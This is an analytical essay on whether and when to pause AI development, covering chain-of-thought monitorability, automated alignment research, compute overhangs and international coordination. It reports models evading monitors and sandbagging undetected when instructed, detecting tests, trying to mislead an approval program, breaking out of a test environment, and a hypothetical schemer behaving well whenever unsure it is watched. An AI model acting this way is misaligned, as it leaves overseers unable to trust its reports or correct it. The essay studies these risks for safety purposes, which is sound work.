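Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model can't easily keep its plans out of the text. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which was reassuring. Its Astra model is much better at this. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than Sol's at most output lengths.

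OpenAI also told Astra to try to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out certain kinds of sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

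Optimists reply that these models mostly evaded monitoring because OpenAI told them to, which shows that they can hide things but not that they are inclined to. Astra also broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and monitors can watch what a model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI is still studying the problem and says it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

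A pessimist would worry that a model's behaviour looks better partly because developers can see less of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol and Astra each misbehave in 100 tasks, and a monitor flags 80 of Sol's but only 40 of Astra's. The number of flags falls by half even though behaviour hasn't changed. Nothing OpenAI has reported shows that this happened, and the 0% score came from checking what the model did. But an improved score is weaker evidence of better behaviour the more the safety test depends on reading the model's reasoning.

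### Whether the evidence carries over

All this evidence comes from models that people can still correct, but the decision about pace depends on models they may be unable to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a failure with such models would be permanent. Anthropic says its risk assessment is limited by the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

How much a good test result should reassure you depends on how often a scheming model would get the same result. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be aligned or scheming, and that an aligned model would pass a set of tests 99% of the time. If a scheming model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is scheming from 50% to about 9%. If a scheming model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 48%. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree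 about how often a scheming model would pass can therefore both reason correctly from the same result and reach different conclusions.

Astra could tell only about half the time that it was being tested. A schemer with the same ability could still avoid giving itself away in the other half of the tests by behaving well whenever it was unsure, and acting on its real goals only when it was confident that nobody was testing it.

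Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by making them realistic. Anthropic has built tests using its own code and real work sessions in which a model would have had an especially good chance to undermine the company. It also monitors real use, where there is no test to recognise. Even so, a scheming model might wait for a better opportunity than any it has today.

The evidence may carry over to future models to some extent, because each new model resembles the one before it and companies can check whether methods that worked on one generation still work on the next. If Belrose's white-box argument is right, training also acts on a model's hidden plans, so good behaviour is less likely to be faked. But none of this evidence comes from a model that could have taken over, so it can strengthen the case that current methods will keep working but can't show that they will.

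### What would change people's minds

Optimists about alignment should worry much more if developers catch a model pursuing a hidden goal over a long period without anyone telling it to, especially if the model had passed its alignment tests. They should worry even more if further training teaches the model to hide the goal better instead of removing it. Most of the misbehaviour reported so far has been a way of completing a task someone gave the model.

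Pessimists might be persuaded by a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Another good score would not be enough to persuade them. Such a method would matter most to people like Ben who doubt that anyone would notice a failure. People who expect the work to take decades would also want evidence that developers could fix any problems found this way.

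A blind trial could inform both optimists and pessimists about alignment. One team would train hidden goals into some models, and a second team would try to identify those models. They would repeat the trial with each new generation of models. If the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, pessimists would have less reason to think that failures will go unnoticed, while if it began to fail, optimists would have less reason to trust their tests. Some doubt would remain, because a goal that people train into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

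## Whether safety research needs more capable models

Evidence about alignment is more useful if it comes from models like the ones people are worried about. This gives even people who fear losing control of AI a reason to let it improve for a while before slowing it down. Suppose the world could delay AI progress by only twelve months. A delay now would give researchers time to study models that are fairly safe to work with but may lack the faults that matter most. A delay near human level would let them study models that are more likely to have those faults but are also more dangerous to run. People disagree about which delay would reduce the risk more.

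More capable models may also do more of the research themselves, as Greenblatt and Larsen assume. This is separate from what people can learn by studying a model, which would matter even if humans did all the research.

### The case for waiting

In the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first attempt. Engineers fix software bugs and design flaws in cars by watching how the system behaves, choosing a correction and making it, which she calls a feedback loop. She thought a pause would break this loop because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. In her view, developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so they had little left to learn from it.

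Belrose supported this with the field's history. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little and might have done harm, because plausible but false ideas spread when no experiment could refute them. She expected the same to happen during a pause.

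But researchers before 2020 had no capable models, while researchers during a pause would still have the best existing ones. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that people could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023.

Belrose's argument also gets weaker as AI improves. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, but a pause today would leave them with models that have broken out of a test environment and can hide some kinds of sabotage when told to. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, thinks pausing shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing useful. He worries that the same is true of a pause today, though he supports efforts to make a later pause possible.

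Zach Stein-Perlman argued that people should save their limited time for *crunch time*, the period shortly before developers deploy a critical system. He defined a critical system as one that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, or could decisively reduce the danger if aligned. He expected alignment research to be especially productive then and the risks to be easier to demonstrate. He also thought a developer with more time at that point would be more likely to accept the extra burden of making its system safe. Nick Bostrom similarly expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study a nearly finished system.

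Stein-Perlman's 2023 verdicts on several kinds of slowdown show what this implies:

| Slowdown | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows down equally | Great | It delays dangerous AI and lengthens crunch time |
| A strong global treaty | Great | It stops unsafe development everywhere, unless it collapses |
| Leading companies slow down together in crunch time | Great | They get more time when it is most valuable |
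| Leading companies slow down together now | Bad | They use up the lead they will need later |
| A US moratorium now | Bad | Progress speeds up afterwards, and less careful companies may catch up |

Both early slowdowns that Stein-Perlman called bad let rivals catch up. If every developer slowed equally, starting early would not use up anyone's lead, and he thought extra time was good even before crunch time. His argument is therefore much stronger against an early pause by a few companies than against an early global one.

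### The case for pausing early

An early pause is easier to correct than a late one. If researchers stop making progress during an early pause, governments can lift the pause and let models become a little more capable. But if governments wait too long to pause, they may lose control of AI first.

Supporters of an early pause add that very few people have worked on alignment theory, compared with the effort that goes into building AI, so theoretical work may still have a lot to offer. It also doesn't require a dangerous model. Belrose takes the field's little progress so far as evidence that theory doesn't work without capable models to test it on. But either bad methods or too few people could explain the little progress, so it doesn't show who is right.

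Davidson also has a political worry, that people may be less willing to pause again if nothing useful comes of an early pause. He accepts that an early pause could also make a later one more likely, and others in the discussion argue that it would build the institutions and set the precedent for a later pause. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects the first few years of extra time to be the most valuable for alignment research. If researchers solve the easiest problems first each time, several short pauses at different levels of capability might achieve more than one long pause.

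People who plan to wait also need to recognise when to stop waiting. In 2023 Stein-Perlman expected about a year's warning before crunch time, starting when models began to show nearly dangerous abilities. One commenter asked for warning signs that AI had not yet shown but very probably would before it became dangerous. Another thought crunch time had already begun.

The case for pausing later depends on how much more useful a later pause would be. The discussion with Davidson includes a tentative guess that a pause would do about ten times as much good once AI could help significantly with the problem. If so, waiting for a late pause would be better than a guaranteed early pause of the same length, as long as the late one had more than a 10% chance of happening. If the late pause would do only twice as much good, it would need more than a 50% chance. Both thresholds should be higher, because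 this calculation ignores the risk of losing control on the way to more capable AI.

The researcher Thomas Kwa, who made a case for waiting, listed ways it could be wrong:

- People might be able to pause early at little cost.
- AI might pose a significant risk before it speeds up research much, so people would have to pause early.
- Humans might have to do safety research themselves because its results are harder to check, even after AI has automated the rest of AI research.
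- The heads of AI companies might be good at managing safety research, because their experience of making AI more capable carries over.
- It might be easy to pause indefinitely once everyone realises that AI is about to become dangerous.

If the first or last item is true, people have less need to use pauses sparingly. The fourth concerns who should manage the research more than when to do it. Two papers give some support to the worry about checking results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks where a person's approval doesn't show that the answer is right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems reduced known faults in models, but only faults that existing tests could measure.

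Kwa thought the evidence mostly ruled out AI becoming dangerous before it was useful for research. Someone replied that the harmlessness of today's models was little evidence that a model capable of doubling the speed of alignment research would also be harmless. Kwa answered that models were improving at programming and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or good at covert sabotage. He said he would change his mind if their research judgement stopped improving while their misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

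Kwa wrote this before the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's release of Astra. OpenAI's tests since then give his view mixed support. Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol but was far better at controlling its written reasoning, so at least one ability that helps a model act covertly can improve a lot from one model to the next.

### How an overhang builds up

Whenever it starts, a pause can make later progress faster. Developers can improve AI by spending more on training, buying more efficient chips or finding better algorithms, and a pause may not stop all three. An overhang can build up as follows:

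1. Governments stop companies from training more capable models.
2. Engineers keep improving chips, and researchers keep improving algorithms.
3. Nobody can use the improvements to train a more capable model, so they accumulate.
4. When the pause ends, companies use all of the improvements at once.
5. The next model is much more capable than the last, and researchers never get to study the models that would have come in between.

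If past trends in algorithms and chips continued through a two-year pause, each dollar spent on training would go roughly 14 times as far afterwards. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would contribute a factor of eight. Belrose gives a doubling time of two and a half years for chip performance per dollar, which would contribute a factor of about 1.7.

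The estimate for algorithms ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the combined figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 48. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and those people would have less computing power for experiments.

Some capability gains may come during the pause itself. Belrose points out that cheaper computing makes existing models more capable, since they can try many answers and check their own work. The AI Futures Project sees similar gaps in its proposal for a temporary American pause, during which companies could stockpile training data for later and their human engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

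### A model of how a pause could backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, written as a contribution to the pause debate, suggests that a pause could make takeoff faster even if it delays it. In the model, AI's capability is the sum of three quantities, each measured in factors of ten:

capability = log(spending) + log(chip efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

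Each quantity in the model has a limit, and its overhang is how much it can still grow. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed threshold, so if one quantity has grown less by then, the others must have grown more.

As an invented example, suppose takeoff starts once software, spending and chips have contributed 12 points in total. Without a pause, each contributes four. If a pause limits software to two, spending and chips have to contribute the other ten. Takeoff then starts later, but with two extra points of software progress still available.

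This matters because software can improve fastest during takeoff. People need time to build data centres and chip factories, but AI systems can write better software almost as soon as they can do research. The speed of takeoff is the sum, across all overhangs, of how much of each remains multiplied by how quickly AI developers can use it up.

Higher spending also speeds up takeoff because a company can use the computers that trained an AI to run many copies of it. Under the takeoff model's assumptions, spending 100 times as much on training lets a company run ten times as many copies. Because the copies partly duplicate each other's work, having ten times as many speeds up software progress only about threefold.

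If companies use up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff, one estimate of the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten per year. When the effect of extra copies is included, it rises from 24 to 52. The figures are meant to be illustrative rather than predictive, and most of the increase comes from the assumption about copies.

The simulation was of faster spending and not of a pause. The author extends the result to pauses by analogy, on the assumption that a pause mainly slows software progress while spending and chips continue to grow. Several other assumptions matter:

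- **A fixed starting point:** takeoff begins at the same level of capability whichever mix of spending, chips and software produced it.
- **A sudden acceleration:** AI developers use up the remaining overhangs far faster once takeoff starts. The author set the basic rate at 100 times its earlier level, and calls this choice arbitrary.
- **No control over speed:** companies advance as fast as the technology allows. A commenter objected that strong coordination could keep progress far below that maximum.
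- **No benefit from the pause:** the model measures only the speed of takeoff, so it leaves out any safety research that people do in the meantime.

In the model, increasing spending earlier doesn't change takeoff speed if companies would have reached maximum spending before takeoff anyway. The author also warns that the post, which took 33 hours of work, may be wrong in important ways. The post shows well how a badly designed pause could backfire, but gives little reason to think that most pauses would.

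A pause can avoid much of the problem if it covers chips and algorithms as well as training, as Karnofsky wanted, or if governments lift it in small steps. In the comments on Belrose's essay, Manheim agreed that stopping and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said nobody was proposing that. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a gradual exit, because rivals who kept developing AI would pressure them to lift the pause quickly. She also thought a gradual exit would reduce the overhang but not eliminate it. A short pause builds up less of an overhang, and a slowdown that continues through takeoff limits how fast anyone can use it.

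### What findings from small and large models suggest

Some alignment problems barely appear in small models. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated tasks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this consistently in only two of 12 open-source models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Someone who studied only small models might have concluded that the problem hardly existed.

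Larger models tended to have more severe misalignment. The correlation was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variation, though the sample was only 12 models. Stopping training earlier prevented the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the model's performance on its task. Researchers needed large models to find the problem, but could then reduce it fairly easily.

The jump in Astra's control over its written reasoning also helps the case for waiting to pause, because nobody could have measured it without building a model like Astra. But it shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. Something researchers learn just before a late pause might no longer be true of the first model they build after it.

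Other research has started with very small models. In his personal note *Slow down AI*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak observes that much of the progress in interpretability came from them. For example, Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that they could pick out recognisable concepts inside a tiny single-layer language model. In 2024 they used the same basic method on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. But Matuschak thinks some methods, such as training on people's ratings, probably do work better on more capable AI.

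These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the need for more capable models depends on the kind of research. Researchers can't study how models hide their reasoning using a model too weak to do so, but they can start developing methods for reading a model's internal workings on a toy model. The cases also support having built today's models more than they support building stronger ones before a pause, because researchers could keep studying Astra and the large open-source models during a pause that started now.

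### The split within the AI Futures Project

Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow down aggressively before the Automated Coder milestone. Some think starting today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They don't say in their post who holds which view. They also differ on when they expect the milestone, which matters because a country that slows down alone can use up its lead.

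Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at its present pace. If Automated Coder was six months away at full speed, the United States would reach it with half its lead left for takeoff. If it was three years away, China would catch up after two years, when the United States had made only a third of the progress needed to reach it. This example overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose, since the project expects China to slow down too if it has less American work to learn from. But it shows why someone who expects Automated Coder in 2027 might start slowing down now and someone who expects it in 2030 might wait.

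An early start would also add more time before Automated Coder than after it. The project says this could be good or bad, depending on which capability levels carry the most risk. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes during takeoff would see less benefit in starting early than someone who worries about the models that come before it.

An early start might even give the United States a larger lead at more dangerous levels of capability, if companies used the time to improve their security enough that China could no longer steal their best models.

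The project also worries that a government planning to slow down later might change its mind, whereas starting early would set a precedent.

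## How much alignment research AI systems can do

A more capable model gives researchers something better to study and can also do some of the research. How long a delay has to be depends heavily on how much of the research the model can do.

Suppose making superintelligence safe would take today's researchers ten years without AI's help. If AI could do all of that work 100 times as fast, it would take about five weeks. But some of the work may stay at human speed, such as reading results, arguing about what they mean and deciding whether to trust a system. If that is 10% of the work, it still takes a year. AI does the rest in about a month, for a total of about 13 months.

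In general, if a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then:

time needed = original time × (h + (1 − h)/s)

For ten years of work, this gives:

| Share that stays at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 1.1 years | 2.4 months |

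Engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the top row, making AI ten times faster saves less than eight months, because people still do the slow part. Two people could agree that alignment takes ten years of human work and that AI will be 100 times as fast, yet one would ask for a few months and the other for three years because they disagree about how much of the work AI can do. The formula assumes that human and AI work can't overlap, and that nobody speeds up the human part by hiring more people.

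The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became Anthropic's bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

### From assistant to handoff

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that people should first build what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), rather than try to work out directly how to align a superintelligence. An alignment MVP is AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

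He argues that an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. Even if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, building an MVP first would probably be faster. They might also be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly.

AI would take over the research gradually, and people would need to be sure of different things along the way:

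1. **AI assists.** People choose the problem and how to measure success, while AI writes code, runs experiments and looks for methods that score well. People have to be able to tell whether the results are right and whether a better score means a safer model. They also have to keep the AI from doing serious harm while it works.
2. **AI leads under review.** AI proposes research directions, invents new measures and drafts the argument that the next model is safe. People act like a funding body assessing the projects it has paid for. They have to catch serious mistakes, including deliberate ones, and keep up with the amount of work AI produces.
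3. **AI does work people cannot fully check.** This is the handoff. People can no longer judge the research, so they have to judge the AI that did it. They need good evidence that a system which worked honestly and well on tasks they could check will do the same on tasks they can't.

By the third stage, each generation of AI also helps decide whether the next is safe. A mistake in judging one model's safety could then affect every model after it.

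An alignment MVP does not require a handoff. Carlsmith thinks people could keep supervising AI researchers that were better at research than they were, perhaps by letting the work run and stepping in only when they found a problem. He would start by automating research that people can check with experiments. A huge amount of this research could then produce better ways of checking everything else. For example, AI researchers could work out in much more detail what happens inside a model, or test many methods of AI-assisted review to see which help people catch errors.

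### What AI researchers have done so far

The best evidence for the first stage comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic. They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery and making things up, and found small open models that had them. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods to reduce it. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored each trained model on several tests and rejected any method that made it much less capable.

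For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and his colleagues also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. AI labour cost about $4 an hour, while the humans were paid $150.

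But the comparison favored the AI researchers, who could try something, see the score and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw its score. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

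They also tried using a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what a handoff would require. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that brought an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit that covered only the same ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

AI did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference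 submission.

Both papers were rejected, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with a 1. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, though most of the study's collaborators had expected them to fail at it. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned to explore approaches for at least 36 hours but settled on one after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised their papers, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

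One grader objected that an agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. The same mistake in alignment research could be disastrous. An AI that checked a few places in a model for signs of scheming and found none might report that the model was safe.

The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have released stronger models since. Both studies mainly used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the kind of task than from the model, which did well when people had already decided what counted as success.

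Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI is starting to move from assisting with AI research to leading it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

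The 26% figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, most of which is not about alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure automation, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work risks introducing errors. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

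### Results that nobody can check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems doing alignment research could mislead people unintentionally. People can easily check whether a program runs or a proof is valid. They are much worse at judging whether the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a strong one. If developers train AI on human approval, it will learn to produce work people approve of, and the mistakes that remain will be the ones people tend to miss.

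They also worry about how people would add up the evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each produce a result that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions because they share the same training. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly wrong even if every paper reported its own result correctly.

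A year earlier, Carlsmith was more hopeful about checking AI's work, because much of alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling sound work from bad. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to get better at checking AI's work, since they need to do it to automate drug research, business planning and their own AI development. He was less hopeful about research that no experiment can test.

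Bowkis and colleagues find science's record less reassuring, because much of it depends on later experiments that exposed earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. People might not discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic until a misaligned AI was already in use.

This disagreement can be partly tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest testing an AI on research problems that people solved too recently for the answers to be in its training data. Neither test would show how well people could check research far beyond their own abilities, but a poor result would be a strong reason not to hand alignment research over to AI.

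### Researchers that might be working against you

A scheming AI could do subtly bad work on purpose, or pretend to be worse at safety research than it is. This would be harder to catch than honest error, because the AI would choose where to put the mistakes.

Suppose AI systems produce 1,600 research results and sabotage 16 of them. If people carefully recheck 50 results at random, they have only about a 40% chance of picking at least one sabotaged result, and they would then have to recognise the sabotage.

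Carlsmith describes three ways around this. The first AI systems good enough for the job might not be schemers, which he finds plausible if developers build them much as they build today's models. If they would be schemers by default, developers might detect the scheming and train it away. As a last resort, people could get useful work out of schemers by accepting only results they could check very thoroughly. He calls this last option scary and would prefer to slow down. If developers did try it, he would want them to use the work to stop relying on schemers as soon as possible.

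The evidence so far shows some cheating but no long-term plan to undermine research. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They warn that the AI systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

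These findings are mildly reassuring, but the models probably had little reason to sabotage anything. The findings are weaker evidence about whether people would catch a model that tried to. OpenAI's Astra could underperform without being detected when told to, so developers can't assume that a lack of visible sabotage means there is none.

People also see very little of the work directly. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to humans. This is a sensible use of people's time if the monitors work well, but if they miss the same problems as the agents, people may never see the cases that matter.

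### The same AI speeds up capability research

Any AI that can do alignment research can probably help build a more powerful AI too. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI helps make AI more capable and one in which it helps make AI safer. He thinks the most frightening scenarios are those where only the first loop accelerates, leaving safety work to a small number of slow humans.

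Capability research may also be easier to automate than alignment research. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader points out that developers can measure capability by fairly objective results such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, while alignment depends on human judgement and may allow no second attempt. Chen and colleagues worry that some faults may appear only when a model has been working for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than the half-hour experiments they ran.

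Greenblatt estimates that without slowing down, a company could do 15 years' worth of capability research but only about five years' worth of safety research. Safety research would go faster with automation but still fall further behind capability research.

Confidence that AI systems can do alignment research is a reason to shorten a delay, not to skip it. Carlsmith says that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, how much time they have still matters. A pause could also free up computing power for safety research. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety, a figure that Business Today says the company considers conservative. If it raised that to 90% during a pause, its safety researchers would have 15 times as much computing power. They might not be able to use it all well, since some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

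### Work that depends on judgement

Some alignment questions can't be settled by running an experiment, or at least not yet. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds by how soon AI is likely to automate them:

- **Carrying out a clear plan**, such as running a standard test on a new model. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within six to twelve months.
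- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a new test for flattery. AI is improving quickly here but still needs people.
- **Turning a vague worry into a precise question**, such as defining deception well enough to be sure a test measures the right thing. He expected AI to make people about twice as productive at this, with no great leap within 18 months.
- **Deciding what matters**, such as which research to pursue or how far to trust a model. He expected this to be the last to go.

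If a fifth of the ten years' work in the earlier example were of the third kind, doubling people's productivity would still leave a year of it, even if AI did everything else instantly. Africa admits that there is very little data on how good AI is at this kind of work. But his forecast fits the performance of Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which could run any experiment but chose poor ones.

Chen and colleagues found that giving AI systems a human idea to start from didn't improve their research results. But the research still relied on human judgement, because people had chosen the faults and built the tests before the AI started. This is much of the work that Africa expects humans to keep doing.

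Carlsmith accepts that people are bad at evaluating this kind of research, as centuries of disagreement in philosophy suggest. But he doesn't think AI will necessarily find it hard, since the research doesn't have to wait for slow experiments and he already finds the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He is also cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP would take no great conceptual breakthrough, only much more of the experimental work researchers already do.

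Someone would still have to judge from all the experiments together whether the system was safe. Africa thinks a lot depends on whether several independent lines of evidence could be enough to make that judgement. If so, people could rely on research they know how to check, and AI's poor judgement would matter less. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about shared assumptions is the main reason to doubt that the evidence would be independent.

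### How trust changes the preferred pace

If you expect AI to do almost all alignment research well, and expect people to be able to tell whether it has, you should want to pause AI development near human level. AI would be most useful then, and ten years of research might take only a few months. You would still need safeguards against harm from an AI you hadn't yet checked.

If you trust AI with experiments but not with judgement, you have a reason to want AI development to slow down earlier. Once people are the bottleneck, a more capable AI adds danger without saving much time. Opus 4.8 could already search for ways to reduce known faults, so a slowdown near today's level would keep much of the help you trust. The slowdown would have to last for years, because people would need that long to do the work that requires judgement.

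If you think AI systems doing alignment research are likely to sabotage it, or to make mistakes that nobody notices, you should not want AI to approach human level at all. Soares fears that their research might only give people confidence in a wrong answer. You would want humans to do the work instead, perhaps humans with enhanced intelligence. Carlsmith supports research into enhancement, but worries that it would require holding AI back for longer than anyone will manage.

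Even then, AI could help show that alignment was going badly. To trust a claim that a model is safe, you have to believe that nobody has missed anything. But if an AI researcher finds a way to make a model reveal a hidden goal, people can repeat the experiment and check the result themselves, whether or not they trust the AI.

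## How long a slowdown can last

People may need months, years or decades to solve alignment, but they will only get as much time as their rivals and governments allow. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five plans and ranked them by how much political will each would take:

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time it buys for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
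| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives a figure of about 45% for Plan D, which it describes as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people at each company trying to get safety measures adopted. He still thought people should work mainly on improving Plans C and D, which gives company staff and their bosses a lot of responsibility.

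In his newer estimates, made for *AI 2040*, an international agreement removes 26 percentage points of risk instead of 38. He puts the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still 45% under Plan D. *AI 2040* also labels the plans a little differently. Its Plan B means sabotaging China's AI development, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

### How long a leader can pause alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a model that explains how these estimates could both be true. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, for example by training on the answers of the leader's models. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it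 slows down as it catches up.

Let *u* be the amount of progress the follower gets from copying divided by the amount it gets from its own research, measured when the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

If a follower is six months behind and copying gives it four times as much progress as its own research, it needs about twelve months to catch up. It would need only six if it copied nothing.

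In this version of the model, the leader could also gain a lot of time by preventing copying. Only a fifth of the follower's progress comes from its own research, so if copying ended on the day the leader paused, the follower would need 30 months to close the six-month gap. Better security could therefore lengthen a pause more than almost anything else one country can do by itself.

In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the leader can pause alone for at most about 12 months. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so the result isn't independent evidence for the project's estimate. The model matches those figures only if copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

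A leader that slows down without stopping can gain more time than this. In the model, takeoff takes 18 months if the leader puts half its computing power into making AI more capable. If it cut that share to about 0.85%, takeoff would last almost 47 months and the leader would still finish just ahead of the follower. But if the leader cut the share to 0.5% and put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

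In the model, two of the rules the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies increase the total risk to the world if the rival keeps racing, even though they make the American developer safer. These rules, the monthly risk cap and the lag on models used for research, slow development most towards the end of takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability, whereas minimum compute shares spread the delay out. Slowing down late was supposed to be the main advantage of a cap, so a government may need to choose a different rule if an unregulated rival is close behind.

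An American slowdown would be easy to reverse. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could tighten its limit on risk if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. But the government would have to set that limit first, and the project does not expect the company that wins the race to slow down on its own.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

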